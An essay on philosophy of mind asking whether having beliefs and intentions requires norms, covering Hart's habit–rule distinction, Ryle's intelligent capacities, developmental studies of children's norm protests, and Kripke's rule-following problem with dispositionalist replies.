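# Does having beliefs and intentions require norms? Habits, practices and the attribution of mental states

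## The question and the concepts it needs

In the philosophy of mind, normativism is the view that being subject to norms is part of what it is to have beliefs, or any other state that is about something. A normativist thinks that someone who believes it is raining when it isn't has a belief they ought not to have, and that this "ought" comes from the nature of belief itself. Opponents reply that beliefs are true or false and have causes and effects, and that any "ought" comes from somewhere else, such as the believer's wish to get things right. The dispute goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein's remarks on following a rule, and Saul Kripke's 1982 book about those remarks revived it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Normativity of Meaning and Content* (2009, revised 2022) reports little consensus.

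We can put the same question in terms of habits and practices. A habit is an acquired regularity in behaviour, like taking the same seat on the bus every morning. Sitting elsewhere one day breaks the habit but is not in itself a mistake. A practice is an activity in which a participant can go wrong, as a chess player does by moving a rook diagonally. The question is whether believing and intending are like practices in this respect, or whether regular behaviour and its causes are enough for someone to have beliefs and intentions. We can also ask whether the same answer holds for *saying* that somebody believes something.

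Notes from the Wired's *Rational Animals by Donald Davidson* (2025) retells an example from Norman Malcolm, an American philosopher who followed Wittgenstein. A dog chases the neighbour's cat. The cat runs towards an oak, swerves at the last moment and disappears up a maple. The dog doesn't see the swerve, rears up against the oak and barks into its branches. People watching from a window say, "He thinks that the cat went up that oak."

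The dog is mistaken because it believes the cat is in the oak when the cat is in the maple. Barking at an oak is not in itself a mistake, since the same behavior would be appropriate if the dog were after a squirrel that was up there. Nor is it enough that the dog fails to get what it wants. A dog that saw the cat swerve and barked helplessly under the maple would also fail, but it would not be wrong about anything. Without the belief, the dog is only barking near a cat, which is not a mistake.

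The people at the window can also go wrong, and in more ways than the dog. What they say may be false, because it was the squirrel and not the cat. They can also choose the wrong words. If the oak is the oldest tree in the garden, does the dog think that the cat went up the oldest tree in the garden? Davidson, the American philosopher who made Malcolm's story famous, used questions like this to argue that nothing in a dog's behaviour settles which description of its belief is right. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Minds*, David Armstrong answered that ordinary remarks about dogs only pick out the situation that the belief concerns, and leave open how the dog conceives of it. That seems a fair account of what the people at the window are doing.

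A more general mistake would be to credit a dog with a kind of state that no dog has. This is the charge of anthropomorphism, or reading human traits into animals. Kristin Andrews rejects it for the ordinary case. As *Belief and representation in nonhuman animals* summarises her view, the science of animal minds has to explain what animals do in terms of mental states, and can do so without problematic anthropomorphism.

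Malcolm himself understood the remark from the window more modestly. He would say that the dog "thinks" the cat is up the tree, but not that it "has the thought", since having the thought suggests framing a proposition. Tove Österman, in *MacIntyre and Malcolm on the Continuity Between the Animal and the Human*, takes his point to be that such a remark describes what the dog does in its circumstances, without adding a hypothesis about a hidden cause. If that is right, a mistaken attribution is more like misreading a movement, such as taking a stretch for a wave, than like guessing wrongly about something hidden.

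### The terms

A *belief* is a state of taking something to be so. People can believe something without thinking about it at the time, as most people do when they are asleep and still believe that Paris is in France. Something can also carry information without having beliefs. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, point out that people can learn about the world from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, although neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

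The *content* of a belief is what it is a belief about, and English usually gives it in a "that" clause. Starzak and Newen separate the content from the attitude a subject has towards it. The separation matters because the same content can go with different attitudes, as when a person believes, hopes or merely imagines that the cat is in the oak. Two beliefs can also differ in content when they concern the same fact. Somebody may believe that Benjamin Franklin invented bifocals and not believe that the first postmaster general of the United States did, although Franklin was that postmaster. The oldest tree in the garden caused trouble for the same reason, since somebody may believe that the cat is in the oak and not believe that it is in the oldest tree, even if the oak is the oldest tree.

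An *intention* is a state of being set on doing something, and its content is the thing to be done. If the dog intends to catch the cat and does not, its intention has failed but was not false. An intention can still be criticised as irrational, given what the subject believes and wants. Beliefs and desires are hard to identify separately. Bennett (1991) observes in *How to read minds in behavior* that behaviour shows what an animal wants only to someone who knows what it thinks, and vice versa. The dog's barking is evidence of a belief about the cat only if we assume that the dog is after the cat.

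*Attribution* is saying or judging that someone or something has a mental state. The *attributor* makes the attribution, and the *subject* is the one it is about. In the story, the people at the window are the attributors and the dog is the subject.

A *regularity* is a pattern in what happens. A *disposition* is a tendency to respond in a certain way under certain conditions, whether or not those conditions ever arise. A glass, for example, is fragile even if nobody drops it. Neither a regularity nor a disposition implies anything about what ought to happen. If a dog usually barks at the tree where it lost a cat and one day lies down there instead, it has departed from a regularity but done nothing wrong.

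Nobody in this dispute thinks there can be minds without regularities. *Thoughts about Thoughts*, a commentary on research into animal deception, describes acting intentionally as behaving as one does because of what one thinks and wants, and holds that this is compatible with pattern and repetition, provided the pattern is of the right kind. An animal that makes one fixed movement whenever it gets one fixed stimulus does not qualify, but one that brings about the same result by many different movements, in response to many different clues, is a much better candidate. The parties disagree about whether patterns of this richer kind are enough for belief or whether belief also requires something normative.

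A *norm* is a standard for what ought or ought not to be done, and one that someone can violate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually accept two principles about prescriptive norms, though both have critics: "ought" implies "can", and "ought" implies the possibility of violation. The second principle separates norms from laws of nature, which a falling stone, for example, cannot violate.

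Some norms hold only because of what a person happens to want. Anyone who wants to make a hut habitable ought to heat it, but this does not apply to people who do not care about the hut. Normativists need something stronger, a *constitutive norm*, which has to be in force for an activity to be the activity it is. People can still break such a norm while engaged in the activity. Ice hockey, for instance, forbids spearing (jabbing an opponent with the stick), but a player who spears on purpose is still playing ice hockey, and gets a penalty because the rule applies to him. Similarly, normativists hold that a false belief violates the norm for belief but is still a belief.

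Last, a *correctness condition* is what must be the case for a state or act to count as correct. A belief is correct if and only if it is true, so the belief that the cat is in the oak is correct if and only if the cat is in the oak. Hofweber and colleagues illustrate this by comparing belief with imagining. If I imagine that I am the head chef of a French restaurant, the imagining is not defective for being false, but if I believe it, falsity alone makes the belief defective, even if it gives me confidence in the kitchen. The correctness condition itself does not contain the word "ought". Much of the dispute is about the further step from "the belief is correct only if it is true" to "the subject ought to hold it only if it is true".

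### Two places where a norm might enter

Norms might apply to the dog under the oak. Perhaps its belief ought to be true, in which case the dog falls short of a standard by believing what it does. Norms might also apply to the people at the window, who can use the word "thinks" well or badly. An answer to one of these questions does not settle the other, though they are easy to confuse because both concern mistakes and both come up in the same sentence.

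Some philosophers hold that meaning in general is normative, which *The Normativity of Meaning* explains as the idea that meaning is linked to what we ought to do as well as to what we do. If they are right, there are norms for using the word "believes", and a person who applies it to a doorstop violates one. But there are also norms for using the word "granite", and nobody concludes from this that rocks have obligations. The rules for a word bind the people who use it, and whether they also bind the thing it describes is a separate question.

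Attributors may be subject to more specific demands. Davidson's principle of charity, as Amoretti, De Caro and Ervas formulate it in *One Hundred Years of Donald Davidson*, requires an interpreter to assume, other things being equal, that a speaker's beliefs are largely true. As a demand on interpreters, the principle governs which beliefs they ascribe, but doesn't by itself govern which beliefs the speaker should have. Philosophers disagree about whether it is a norm at all, since some take it to state what having contentful states consists in, without implying that anyone ought to do anything.

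Attributors, including researchers, also choose how to define the mental states they attribute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) notes that some scientists who study animal minds count emotional contagion, the spread of a feeling from one animal to another, as enough for empathy, while some philosophical accounts do not. There can be better and worse reasons for choosing one definition over another, but the choice does not change the animals themselves.

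The independence holds in the other direction too. If a norm of truth does bind the dog, it would bind the dog even on an uninhabited island, where no one could attribute beliefs to it. And if someone did say "the dog believes that the cat is in the oak", the sentence could be a plain description, true or false like any other, even though what it describes involves a norm. Similarly, a historian who reports that Roman law forbade something describes a norm without thereby becoming subject to it.

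Interpretivism holds that to have a belief is to be correctly interpretable as having it, so the standards for good interpretation help to determine what a subject believes. These are standards for interpreting the subject correctly, and an interpretivist who claims that there are also standards the subject itself can violate has to argue for that separately.

### The argument

The case for saying that mere regularity is not enough for belief can be set out in four steps:

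1. Nothing is a belief unless it can be correct or incorrect.
2. Where there is a difference between correct and incorrect, a norm binds the subject.
3. Regularities alone never amount to a norm.
4. So a system with nothing but regularities has no beliefs.

The argument is valid, so anyone who accepts the three premises has to accept the conclusion. Suppose a system with nothing but regularities had a belief. By (1), the belief could be correct or incorrect, and so by (2), a norm would bind the system. But by (3), the regularities could not amount to that norm, and the system has nothing else that could.

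The argument works only if "nothing but regularities" is read broadly. Some recent normativists think that the norms of thought apply to thinkers whatever their attitude to them, just as a state's laws apply to citizens who do not accept them. If so, a system that acts purely from habit might still be subject to norms that come from outside it, for example from its community. The phrase therefore has to cover the system's surroundings and history as well as its behaviour. It also has to cover dispositions. Otherwise a dispositionalist, who holds that a person's dispositions fix what they mean or believe, could accept every premise without changing their view.

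Premise (1) is the least contested. Even opponents of normativism accept that beliefs have contents that are true or false, and most of them would add that (1) means nothing more than this.

Premise (2) is disputed because "correct" has more than one sense. Merriam-Webster, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Normativity of Meaning and Content*, lists both "true or accurate" and "proper or appropriate in a particular situation". An anti-normativist reads (1) in the first sense, in which calling a belief correct only classes it as true, and denies that any norm follows. A normativist replies that correctness is a normative notion in belief as it is elsewhere. Normativists can also argue from rules, as Allan Gibbard prefers to do; *The Normativity of Content* contrasts the two approaches and sides with arguments from correctness. Premise (2) leaves open whether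 norms give beliefs their content or beliefs bring norms with them because they already have content. The argument requires only that neither norms nor content occur without the other.

Premise (3) is disputed by philosophers who are willing to talk of norms but think that the right kind of regularity can constitute one. They disagree about which kind that is, proposing regularities such as patterns of correction in a community or the effects for which natural selection preserved a trait. Their opponents answer that each such account either assumes a norm without acknowledging it or leaves the norm out. A parallel argument about intention would replace truth with consistency, both among a person's intentions and between those intentions and their beliefs. Its second and third premises would be open to the same doubts.

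Hofweber and colleagues distinguish two ways of failing to be rational. A toaster is *arational* because the norms of rationality do not apply to it, so it cannot violate them. A person who believes both that Paris is in France and that Paris is not in France is *irrational* because the norms do apply and the person violates them. Step (4) classifies merely regular systems as arational, like the toaster, rather than irrational.

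This affects what can count as evidence. Contradictions and blunders do not support (4), since the person with contradictory beliefs about Paris still has beliefs. Davidson's denial that creatures without language have beliefs was not a claim that they reason badly, and a list of the errors that language models make would not by itself show that they believe nothing. Suppose that the dog now sees the cat sitting in the maple and goes on barking at the oak. It may still believe that the cat is in the oak, violating a norm that requires it to give up a belief when the facts contradict it. Or it may have a habit of barking at oaks, with no such norm in play. The barking is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart an onlooker must first find out whether the dog is the kind of creature to which the norm applies.

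## What separates a habit from a rule

How often people do something does not show whether they have a habit or follow a rule. H. L. A. Hart, an English philosopher of law, built much of *The Concept of Law* (1961) on this point. He was arguing against John Austin, a nineteenth-century jurist who explained law as the orders of a sovereign whom most people habitually obey. Hart imagines a country that has obeyed King Rex for decades. When Rex dies and his son succeeds him, nobody has yet obeyed the son, so nobody has a habit of obeying him, but his first order may already be law. The habit of obeying Rex lets us predict that people will obey his son too, but it does not give the son the right to make laws. Hart thinks only a rule could do that.

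### Hart's churchgoers

Hart compares two things that members of a group regularly do. Most go to the cinema on Saturday nights, which he calls a habit, and the men bare their heads in church, which he calls a rule. The group criticizes a man who keeps his hat on in church, but not one who stays at home on Saturday. It also regards keeping his hat on as a good reason for the criticism, and the man will often agree. Lastly, at least some members treat baring the head as a standard for the whole group, including themselves, and say that men "ought" to do it or that it is "wrong" not to. Hart calls this attitude the internal point of view.

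Criticism alone does little to show that a rule exists. Suppose one of the Saturday film-goers owns the only car. If he stays at home, his friends have to walk and will complain, but they have no rule that he must go to the cinema. People can also break a rule without being criticised. If a guest at a formal dinner picks up the wrong fork, the hosts may be too polite to mention it. Hart can allow for this, because he requires only that people who share a rule generally regard a breach as a fault.

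Hart's point about good reasons deals with the case of the car owner. The owner's friends object to having to walk, and they would have no complaint if somebody else had a car. Hart's critics found a harder case in the way people stand back from the kerb of a busy road. Anyone who stands too close is told off and usually accepts it, and everybody agrees that one ought to stand back. All of Hart's marks of a rule are present, yet there seems to be no rule. Joseph Raz, Hart's former student, concluded more generally that Hart had not distinguished rules from reasons that everyone accepts.

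One way to defend Hart is to ask what reason the critic would give. At the kerb, the critic would cite the lorries, so the criticism would make no sense on a closed road. In church, the critic need only say "men take their hats off here". This defence seems right for etiquette and games, but it narrows Hart's account. Hart eventually did the same. In a postscript published after his death, in 1994, he accepted that the account fits only conventional rules, which people follow partly because others follow them.

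To explain the internal point of view, Hart imagines an observer who has watched a road junction for a long time and can predict that cars will stop when the light turns red, and perhaps that other drivers will hoot if one doesn't. These predictions leave out the fact that drivers treat the red light as a reason to stop. Hart does not mean that drivers feel an inner pressure. A person may feel compelled to check the stove three times without thinking that anybody ought to, and a man can accept the rule about hats and feel nothing as he takes his off.

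Not every member of the group has to take the internal point of view. Some men may bare their heads only to avoid disapproving looks. But if all of them did it only for that reason, none would disapprove of a man who kept his hat on, and Hart would say that the group no longer had a rule.

A normativist about belief can rely on Hart only so far, because treating something as a standard for everyone seems to involve believing that people ought to do it. Hart was explaining law, so he could assume that churchgoers have beliefs. But a normativist who explained belief by norms, and norms by the internal point of view, would be arguing in a circle. To avoid this, the normativist has to either deny that the norms of belief are social rules of Hart's kind or describe the participants' attitude without mentioning beliefs, as Robert Brandom tries to do by starting from sanctions.

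### Ryle's mountaineer

In *The Concept of Mind*, Gilbert Ryle (1949) contrasts habits with intelligent capacities. When people act from habit, each performance is a copy of the ones before. When they exercise an intelligent capacity, they adjust each performance in the light of earlier ones and are still learning. Most people walk along a pavement out of habit, but a mountaineer crossing icy rocks in the dark, in a high wind, exercises an intelligent capacity, testing each foothold and staying ready for a slip. Ryle thinks that we also acquire the two differently. Recruits learn to shoulder a rifle by drill, repeating the movement until they can do it without thinking. Map-reading takes judgement, which a teacher has to develop by criticism and example.

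Ryle adds that meeting a standard is different from applying one. A good clock keeps time and a well-drilled circus seal does its tricks flawlessly, but neither watches for errors as the mountaineer does.

Hart was writing about groups and Ryle about individual performers, so their distinctions can classify the same act differently. When a man who has gone to church all his life takes off his hat without thinking, he acts from habit for Ryle but complies with a rule for Hart. The mountaineer places his feet intelligently, although no group has a rule about where he should put them. A child who recites the multiplication table by rote and says that seven eights are fifty-four is acting from habit, but the answer is still wrong. What people do from habit can therefore be correct or incorrect, but it is never incorrect just because it departs from the habit.

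Authors also use these words differently. Ryle writes of "habitual practices", which is a natural phrase if a practice is anything people do regularly, but a much odder one if a practice is by definition something that can go wrong. Some legal philosophers likewise say that we have a practice of standing back from the kerb but no rule. So the claim that believing is a "practice" may be controversial or trivial, depending on how the person making it uses the word.

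Ryle's contrast also gives less support than one might expect to the premise that no mere regularity amounts to a norm. He regards intelligent capacities as dispositions too, but more complicated ones. A good mountaineer, for example, is disposed to do many different things on different rocks. A dispositionalist can accept all of this. Self-correction alone doesn't introduce a norm, since a thermostat also turns the heating back on when the room gets cold, without being answerable for the temperature. Ryle could answer that the mountaineer, unlike the thermostat, is trying to get things right. That is true, but "right" already refers to a standard, and the mountaineer's self-correction does not explain where that standard comes from.

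Several philosophers have complained that Ryle makes habits too mechanical. A driver on her usual way to work can brake for a cyclist without interrupting her routine, so habits can be flexible. Bill Pollard, in *Explaining Actions with Habits* (2006), argues that we often explain what people do by their habits, and that what we explain this way are actions, unlike a knee-jerk. Someone who puts the kettle on from force of habit, for example, could have stopped herself. David Owens goes further in *Habitual Agency* (2017). He rejects the common view of habit as a kind of reflex or compulsion, and argues that much of what we do from habit is intentional and free, even though we are not acting on a view about what it would be best to do.

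If Pollard and Owens are right, it is a mistake to use human habits as a model of behaviour without a mind. People who put the kettle on already have beliefs and intentions, whereas the argument about mere regularity concerns systems that may have neither. But a flexible habit is not a norm. In another of Pollard's examples, a driver misses her turning because she carries straight on out of habit. She makes a mistake because she departs from her intention to turn, even though she keeps to her habit.

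### Why a norm must be possible to violate

An exception has different consequences for a law of nature, a habit and a rule. If a stone hung in mid-air, physicists would look for a hidden force, and if they found none they would have to revise the law. If one of Hart's film-goers stays at home one Saturday, he still has the habit, but he loses it after enough Saturdays at home. If a man keeps his hat on in church, the rule still holds and he is at fault. A social rule can also lapse if enough people ignore it for long enough, but until then each of them is breaking it.

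This is one reason for the principle that "ought" implies the possibility of violation. Douglas Lavin (2004), in *Practical Reason and the Possibility of Error*, distinguishes a weak and a strong version of the requirement. The weak version requires that some action would violate the norm if the agent did it, and the strong version also requires that the agent be able to do it. The difference matters for a being that is rational by nature, such as the "holy will" that Kant ascribes to God. Some actions would be irrational for God, so norms of reason can apply to him on the weak version. But he is incapable of those actions, so on the strong version the norms don't apply. Kant thought that "ought" was out of place for such a will.

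Lavin argues that the strong version is incompatible with constitutivism, the view that some principles bind agents because following them is part of what it is to act. As Jeremy Fix sets out the argument, a constitutivist holds that the capacity to act is partly a capacity to follow the principles. If the principles bind only agents who can violate them, then the capacity to act must also be partly a capacity to violate them, which Lavin thinks a constitutivist cannot accept. This sounds wrong because the ability to add, for comparison, does not seem to be partly an ability to get sums wrong, even though everyone who can add sometimes makes mistakes.

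Normativists about belief make a similar claim, but a constitutive norm, like the rule against spearing in ice hockey, can be broken. Leech, in *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws*, reads the laws of logic this way. An illogical thought is still a thought, because it is subject to the standard of logic even though it fails to meet it. A four-sided figure, by contrast, is simply not a triangle, so it does not violate the law that triangles have three sides.

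Nobody can falsely believe that they themselves exist. If the strong version meant that a norm of truth applies to a belief only when the believer could hold that very belief falsely, the norm would not apply to my belief that I exist, and a normativist would have to conclude that I don't believe it. It is more sensible to read the strong version as requiring only that the person can violate the norm in some cases, which they can do with plenty of other beliefs.

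It must be possible to violate a norm, but this doesn't distinguish norms from habits, because anyone can depart from a habit too.

### How children get from "is" to "ought"

Children recognise early that people can break rules. *The Sources of Normativity* (Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello, 2008) cites a 1998 study by Kalish in which five-year-olds knew that somebody could break the rule against bathing in one's clothes, but that nobody could break the law that humans do not fly. Younger children cannot manage such interviews, so Rakoczy and colleagues tested whether two- and three-year-olds would object when someone else made a mistake.

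The first study involved twenty-four two-year-olds and twenty-four three-year-olds. An adult showed each child how to get a wooden block into a gutter at the end of a board, either by pushing the block with a bat or by tilting the board. In the experimental condition, the adult called pushing "daxing" and treated tilting as a mistake. A puppet named Max then said he was going to dax, but tilted the board. In the control condition, the adult presented both actions as equally good, and Max said only that he was going to show the child something, then tilted the board. The three-year-olds made more protests with normative wording, such as "It does not go like this!", when tilting was a mistake. The two-year-olds did not, but they too protested more in that condition when the researchers also counted commands such as "Take the stick!"

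A better-designed version with twenty-four other three-year-olds kept the rule the same in both conditions. Every child learned a game with coloured blocks. Max said either that he would join the game or that he would rather build, and in both cases he then used the blocks for ordinary building. The children protested far more when he had said he would play. Twenty-four two-year-olds showed the same pattern in a simpler game, though they hardly ever used normative words.

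These children were not just reacting to an unusual or unwelcome action, because Max did exactly the same thing in both conditions. But Brandl, Esken and colleagues (2015), in *Young children's protest*, point out that protest at a broken rule can be explained in more than one way. In the building version, for instance, a child might object because Max says one thing and does another, rather than because he breaks a rule of the game. *Developing an understanding of social norms and games* also argues that the rules that define a game are not social norms, so studies like these tell us little about how children come to understand social norms. This objection seems fair for Hart's rule about hats, but it is less damaging for the question about belief, because normativists take the relevant norms to be constitutive, as the rules of games are.

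The adults in those studies taught the game openly. Schmidt, Butler and colleagues (2016) removed this teaching in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm*. They ran two experiments, each with forty-eight three-year-olds, sixteen to a condition. In the second, an adult pulled junk out of a rubbish bag, laughed at it and did something pointless with it, such as pushing a damaged snail shell along with a piece of wood. Some children saw her do this for their benefit, some saw a stranger do it on purpose at the next table, and some saw the stranger do it by accident, with an "Oops!" Max then moved the object in a different way. Each child saw four such scenes. The average number of scenes in which children protested was 0.94 after a demonstration, 0.81 after the stranger's deliberate action and 0.19 after the accident. In the first experiment, where the objects came out of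 the adult's own bag and some were proper tools, the averages were 1.56, 1.13 and 0.38.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that three-year-olds are "promiscuous normativists", who see norms where there are none. The children responded differently to deliberate and accidental actions, which does suggest that they took the adult to be showing how the thing is done. But in most scenes the children didn't protest, which the researchers think may be partly due to shyness. Their definition of protest was also broad enough to include telling the adult "He does it differently!", which reports a difference without calling it wrong.

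Children can apparently infer a norm from a single deliberate action, without seeing a regularity, but regularities also encourage the inference. In *So it is, so it shall be*, Roberts, Gelman and Ho (2016) told children aged four to thirteen, and adults, about two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks, who differed in harmless ways such as their food and music. The participants then judged individuals who did or did not conform to their group. According to the University of Michigan's *Kids think stereotypes reflect how world should be*, children thought it was bad for a Hibble to behave like a Glerk, although the tendency weakened with age and adults did not share it. Children were also more lenient when the researchers had introduced the characters as individuals ("This one listens to this kind of music") instead of as members of a group.

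Adults may have this tendency too. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* cites a survey of 30 European countries in which people who rated a questionable act, such as paying cash to avoid tax, as more common also tended to rate it as easier to justify. That finding alone could also mean that people overestimate how many others do what they themselves approve of. Based on five studies with 629 children and adults, Tworek and Cimpian propose that people move from "is" to "ought" because they tend to explain a regularity by something in the nature of the things involved. For example, people think that we give roses on Valentine's Day because roses are beautiful, from which they can easily conclude that giving roses is good.

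All of this is evidence about when people *take* something to be a norm. It cannot establish what a norm is, because the researchers had to decide that before they could interpret the results. Rakoczy and colleagues decided which of Max's moves were mistakes when they designed the games. Schmidt and colleagues can say that children see too many norms only because they assume that no norm governs pushing a snail shell with a piece of wood. That assumption is obviously right, but it does not come from the children's protests. On Hart's account, pushing shells this way would be a rule only if a whole group treated it as a standard.

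The experiments don't test the premise that regularities alone never amount to a norm, since people may easily infer "ought" from "is" and the inference may still be a fallacy. In *Categories convey prescriptive information across domains and development*, a project with 747 participants, children aged four to nine said it was wrong for an animal to behave unlike others of its kind. Yet animals have no duty to be typical of their species. If people can see a violation in behaviour that is merely unusual, our own sense that a creature has gone wrong is weak evidence that any norm applies to it.

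It is also unclear which norm the children inferred. A child who sees a woman push a snail shell with a piece of wood might conclude that one pushes shells with wood, that one holds the wood level, or that one pushes shells away from oneself. The woman's single push fits all of these rules and many others. A second push would rule out some of them but never all. Wittgenstein and Kripke developed this into a much more general problem about what any rule requires.

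## Why regular behaviour may not settle what counts as a mistake

In the *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein imagines a pupil learning to write number series. When the teacher says "add 2", he writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on, and she checks his work up to 1000. Then she asks him to carry on, and he writes 1004, 1008, 1012. She tells him that he has gone wrong, but he thinks he is still doing the same thing.

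The pupil has obviously made a mistake, but it is hard to say what makes it one. He hasn't departed from his earlier behaviour, because he had never gone past 1000. The teacher's examples don't settle the matter, since they stopped somewhere too. She may say that she meant him to write 1002 after 1000, but she probably never thought about that step, and she cannot have thought about every step. If she gives him a more explicit instruction, he may misunderstand that as well.

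Wittgenstein states the problem as a paradox: a rule cannot determine what anyone should do, because whatever they do, they have followed the rule on some interpretation. Adding a second rule for interpreting the first doesn't help, since people can interpret the second rule in different ways too. This regress also worried Wilfrid Sellars. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that is not an interpretation of it.

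### Many rules for one series

The numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 fit the formula 2n, where n is the place in the series. They also fit 2n + (n−1)(n−2)(n−3)(n−4), because one of the brackets is zero at each of the first four places. At the fifth place the first formula gives 10, while the second gives 10 + 4×3×2×1 = 34. We can get any other fifth number by multiplying the product of the brackets by a suitable amount. Dividing it by 24, for example, makes the fifth number 11. A longer series doesn't rule out such formulas, since we can add a bracket for each extra number the pupil has written. Even the series with 1004 in it has a formula, which is 2n for the first five hundred places and 4n − 1000 after that.

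In *Making It Explicit* (1994), Robert Brandom uses this point to argue against the idea that acting correctly is just conforming to a regularity. Any behaviour is regular under some descriptions and irregular under others. When the pupil writes 1004, he departs from one pattern that his earlier numbers fit and continues another. If a mistake is a departure from "the" regularity in what he does, we have to say which regularity we mean, and his behaviour so far does not determine which. Brandom compares this to gerrymandering, where electoral districts are drawn in whatever shape produces the desired winner, because someone who is free to choose the description can make any action come out as correct.

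The objection succeeds against the view that a person's past behaviour is enough to fix what counts as a mistake, but it leaves open whether some regularity could be a norm. Anyone who thinks a particular regularity is a norm has to explain what distinguishes it from other regularities, and there are several possible explanations.

### Kripke's sceptic

Kripke made the problem famous in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). In his example, Jones has never added a number as large as 57. (The choice of 57 doesn't matter, since there must be some number larger than any she has added.) When asked what 68 plus 57 is, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that in the past she used "plus" to mean a different function, which Kripke calls "quus". x quus y equals x plus y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If the sceptic is right, Jones should answer 5 if she wants to use the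 word as she always has.

Kripke agrees that this suggestion is crazy, but if it is false, some fact about Jones must make it false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), the sceptic lets her consult every fact about her past behaviour and her mind, and doesn't question her memory. If she still can't find a fact that made "plus" mean plus, there must not be one. Jones might say that she learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, but the sceptic will ask how she knows that "count" didn't mean "quount". To quount is to count in the usual way unless one of the heaps contains 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. A mental picture or a special feeling of meaning plus wouldn't help, since she could have had the same picture or feeling while meaning quus.

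The sceptic concludes that nobody ever means anything by a word. Kripke did not endorse this, and presented the argument only as it had struck him when he read Wittgenstein. Anandi Hattiangadi thinks the conclusion is incoherent. According to Elugardo's review of *Oughts and Thoughts*, her 2007 book on Kripke's argument, her reason is that the conclusion can't imply anything unless it has a meaning itself.

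The conclusion that nobody means or believes anything would also be useless to someone who wants to show that merely regular systems have no beliefs, since it would leave them no worse off than us. A defender of premise (3), that regularities alone never amount to a norm, therefore needs the sceptic to be right about regularities but wrong that nobody means anything. Non-reductionists hold both views. They think that Jones did mean plus, and that this is a basic fact about her which we can't explain in terms of behaviour or dispositions. Kripke called this answer "desperate", because it leaves the nature of that fact mysterious. Boghossian (1989), in *The Rule-Following Considerations*, replied that Kripke had given no argument against it. That seems right, but we should still accept a fact as basic only when attempts to explain it have failed.

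David Lewis thought that some patterns are more natural than others, and that this could explain what Jones meant. Adding is a way of going on the same as before, while quadding is "worse by a disjunction", since it follows one rule for small numbers and another for large ones. If people mean the most natural candidate that fits what they do, Jones meant plus. The same reply would deal with the pupil's series and Brandom's odd descriptions. However, Lewis's notion of naturalness comes from his account of similarity and laws of nature, and Boghossian has objected that it does not obviously apply to mathematical functions. Another objection is that Jones seems to know what she means by "plus" without first working out which function is the most natural. This objection is weaker, since people can know what they mean without knowing what makes them mean it.

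### Three objections to dispositions

The simplest dispositionalist answer to the sceptic is that Jones meant plus because she was already disposed to answer 125 before anybody asked her. This is better than appealing to her past answers, because a disposition covers cases that have not yet come up. If Wittgenstein's pupil was disposed to write 1004 after 1000, he differed from his classmates all along, although his exercise book looked the same as theirs. Kripke has three objections to this answer.

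He argues, first, that dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that Jones would die before she finished reading them, so she has no disposition to give their sum. If we redefine quus to differ from plus only for those numbers, her dispositions will fit both. Simon Blackburn replied that ordinary dispositions also extend to cases that can't happen. A glass is disposed to break if somebody drops it near Alpha Centauri, though it would decay long before it got there. Hattiangadi accepts a version of this reply in which Jones's simpler dispositions, to add single digits and to carry, together cover numbers of any length.

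Boghossian originally found Kripke's objection unconvincing. We know that the volume of an ideal gas would vary inversely with its pressure, even though there are no ideal gases and nobody knows everything that would be true if there were. He admitted that not every idealisation is legitimate. A tortoise can't outrun a hare, even if it could when made much bigger and faster. But he thought Kripke had to show that Jones is like the tortoise. By 2015 Boghossian had come to think that Jones is like the tortoise. She might need a brain the size of the universe to add the longest numbers. With such a brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but that doesn't show that she has the ability to be world champion.

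Even if this is right, it shows only that Jones's dispositions leave open what she means when the numbers are ones nobody will ever add. It doesn't support the answer 5 for 68 plus 57, a sum she can easily work out. A dispositionalist could accept that much indeterminacy.

The second objection is that people are also disposed to make mistakes. Suppose that Smith never carries. To add 68 and 57, she adds 8 and 7, gets 15, writes down the 5 and forgets the 1. Then she adds 6 and 5, writes 11 in front of the 5, and gets 115. She makes the same mistake every time, answering 28 for 19 plus 19. If her dispositions determine what she means by "plus", she means a function that leaves out the carrying, and 115 is the correct answer.

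A determined dispositionalist might accept this about Smith, particularly if nobody could ever persuade her to carry. It is harder to accept in general. Boghossian's example is a person who tends to call a cow "horse" on a dark night if it looks enough like a horse. If the word means whatever this person is disposed to apply it to, then it means something like "horse or horsey-looking cow", and he has made no mistake about the cow. On such a theory, nobody who acts on a disposition can misapply a word. Appealing to the community's dispositions doesn't help, because they include the mistakes that everyone in it would make. As Boghossian puts it, a cow that fools one person on a dark night would also fool seventeen thousand others like him.

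Kripke's third objection is that dispositions don't account for what a speaker ought to say. If Jones means plus, she *should* answer 125 to be faithful to what she meant, though she may not do so if she is tired or careless. A disposition concerns only what she would do. Kripke took this to be the fundamental objection and thought the other two reduced to it.

### Ideal conditions and corrections

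Most replies to the second objection say that only some of a person's dispositions determine what they mean. If Jones is drunk or exhausted, her wrong answers don't count. Jared Warren (2020) proposes that she means plus if she reliably gives the sum in normal situations, in which nothing interferes with her thinking. She can sometimes give other answers, as long as their proportion shrinks towards zero as she answers more questions. Fred Dretske instead chose the conditions in which a person learned the word, and Ruth Millikan appeals to biological function.

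The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects to Warren that Jones might mean a function like quus and miscalculate it every time, even when she is clear-headed. But Warren would say that somebody who reliably gives the sum in normal situations *thereby* means plus, which rules this out. Smith is a better counterexample, since she fails to carry even when she is sober and rested. Warren would have to say that she means something else by "plus" and has been answering correctly.

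Boghossian argues more generally that nobody could specify the ideal conditions without circularity. An Australian who sees a currawong, a black and white bird, may take it for a magpie because he thinks that magpies look like that, because he thinks that there are only magpies nearby, or even because he trusts the Pope and believes that the Pope has said it is a magpie. With suitable background beliefs, almost anything can lead a person to believe almost anything. So the ideal conditions for recognising magpies have to exclude every misleading belief, and there are endlessly many of these. To exclude them, we would have to say in terms of dispositions what it is to have a belief with a given content, which is what the theory was supposed to explain.

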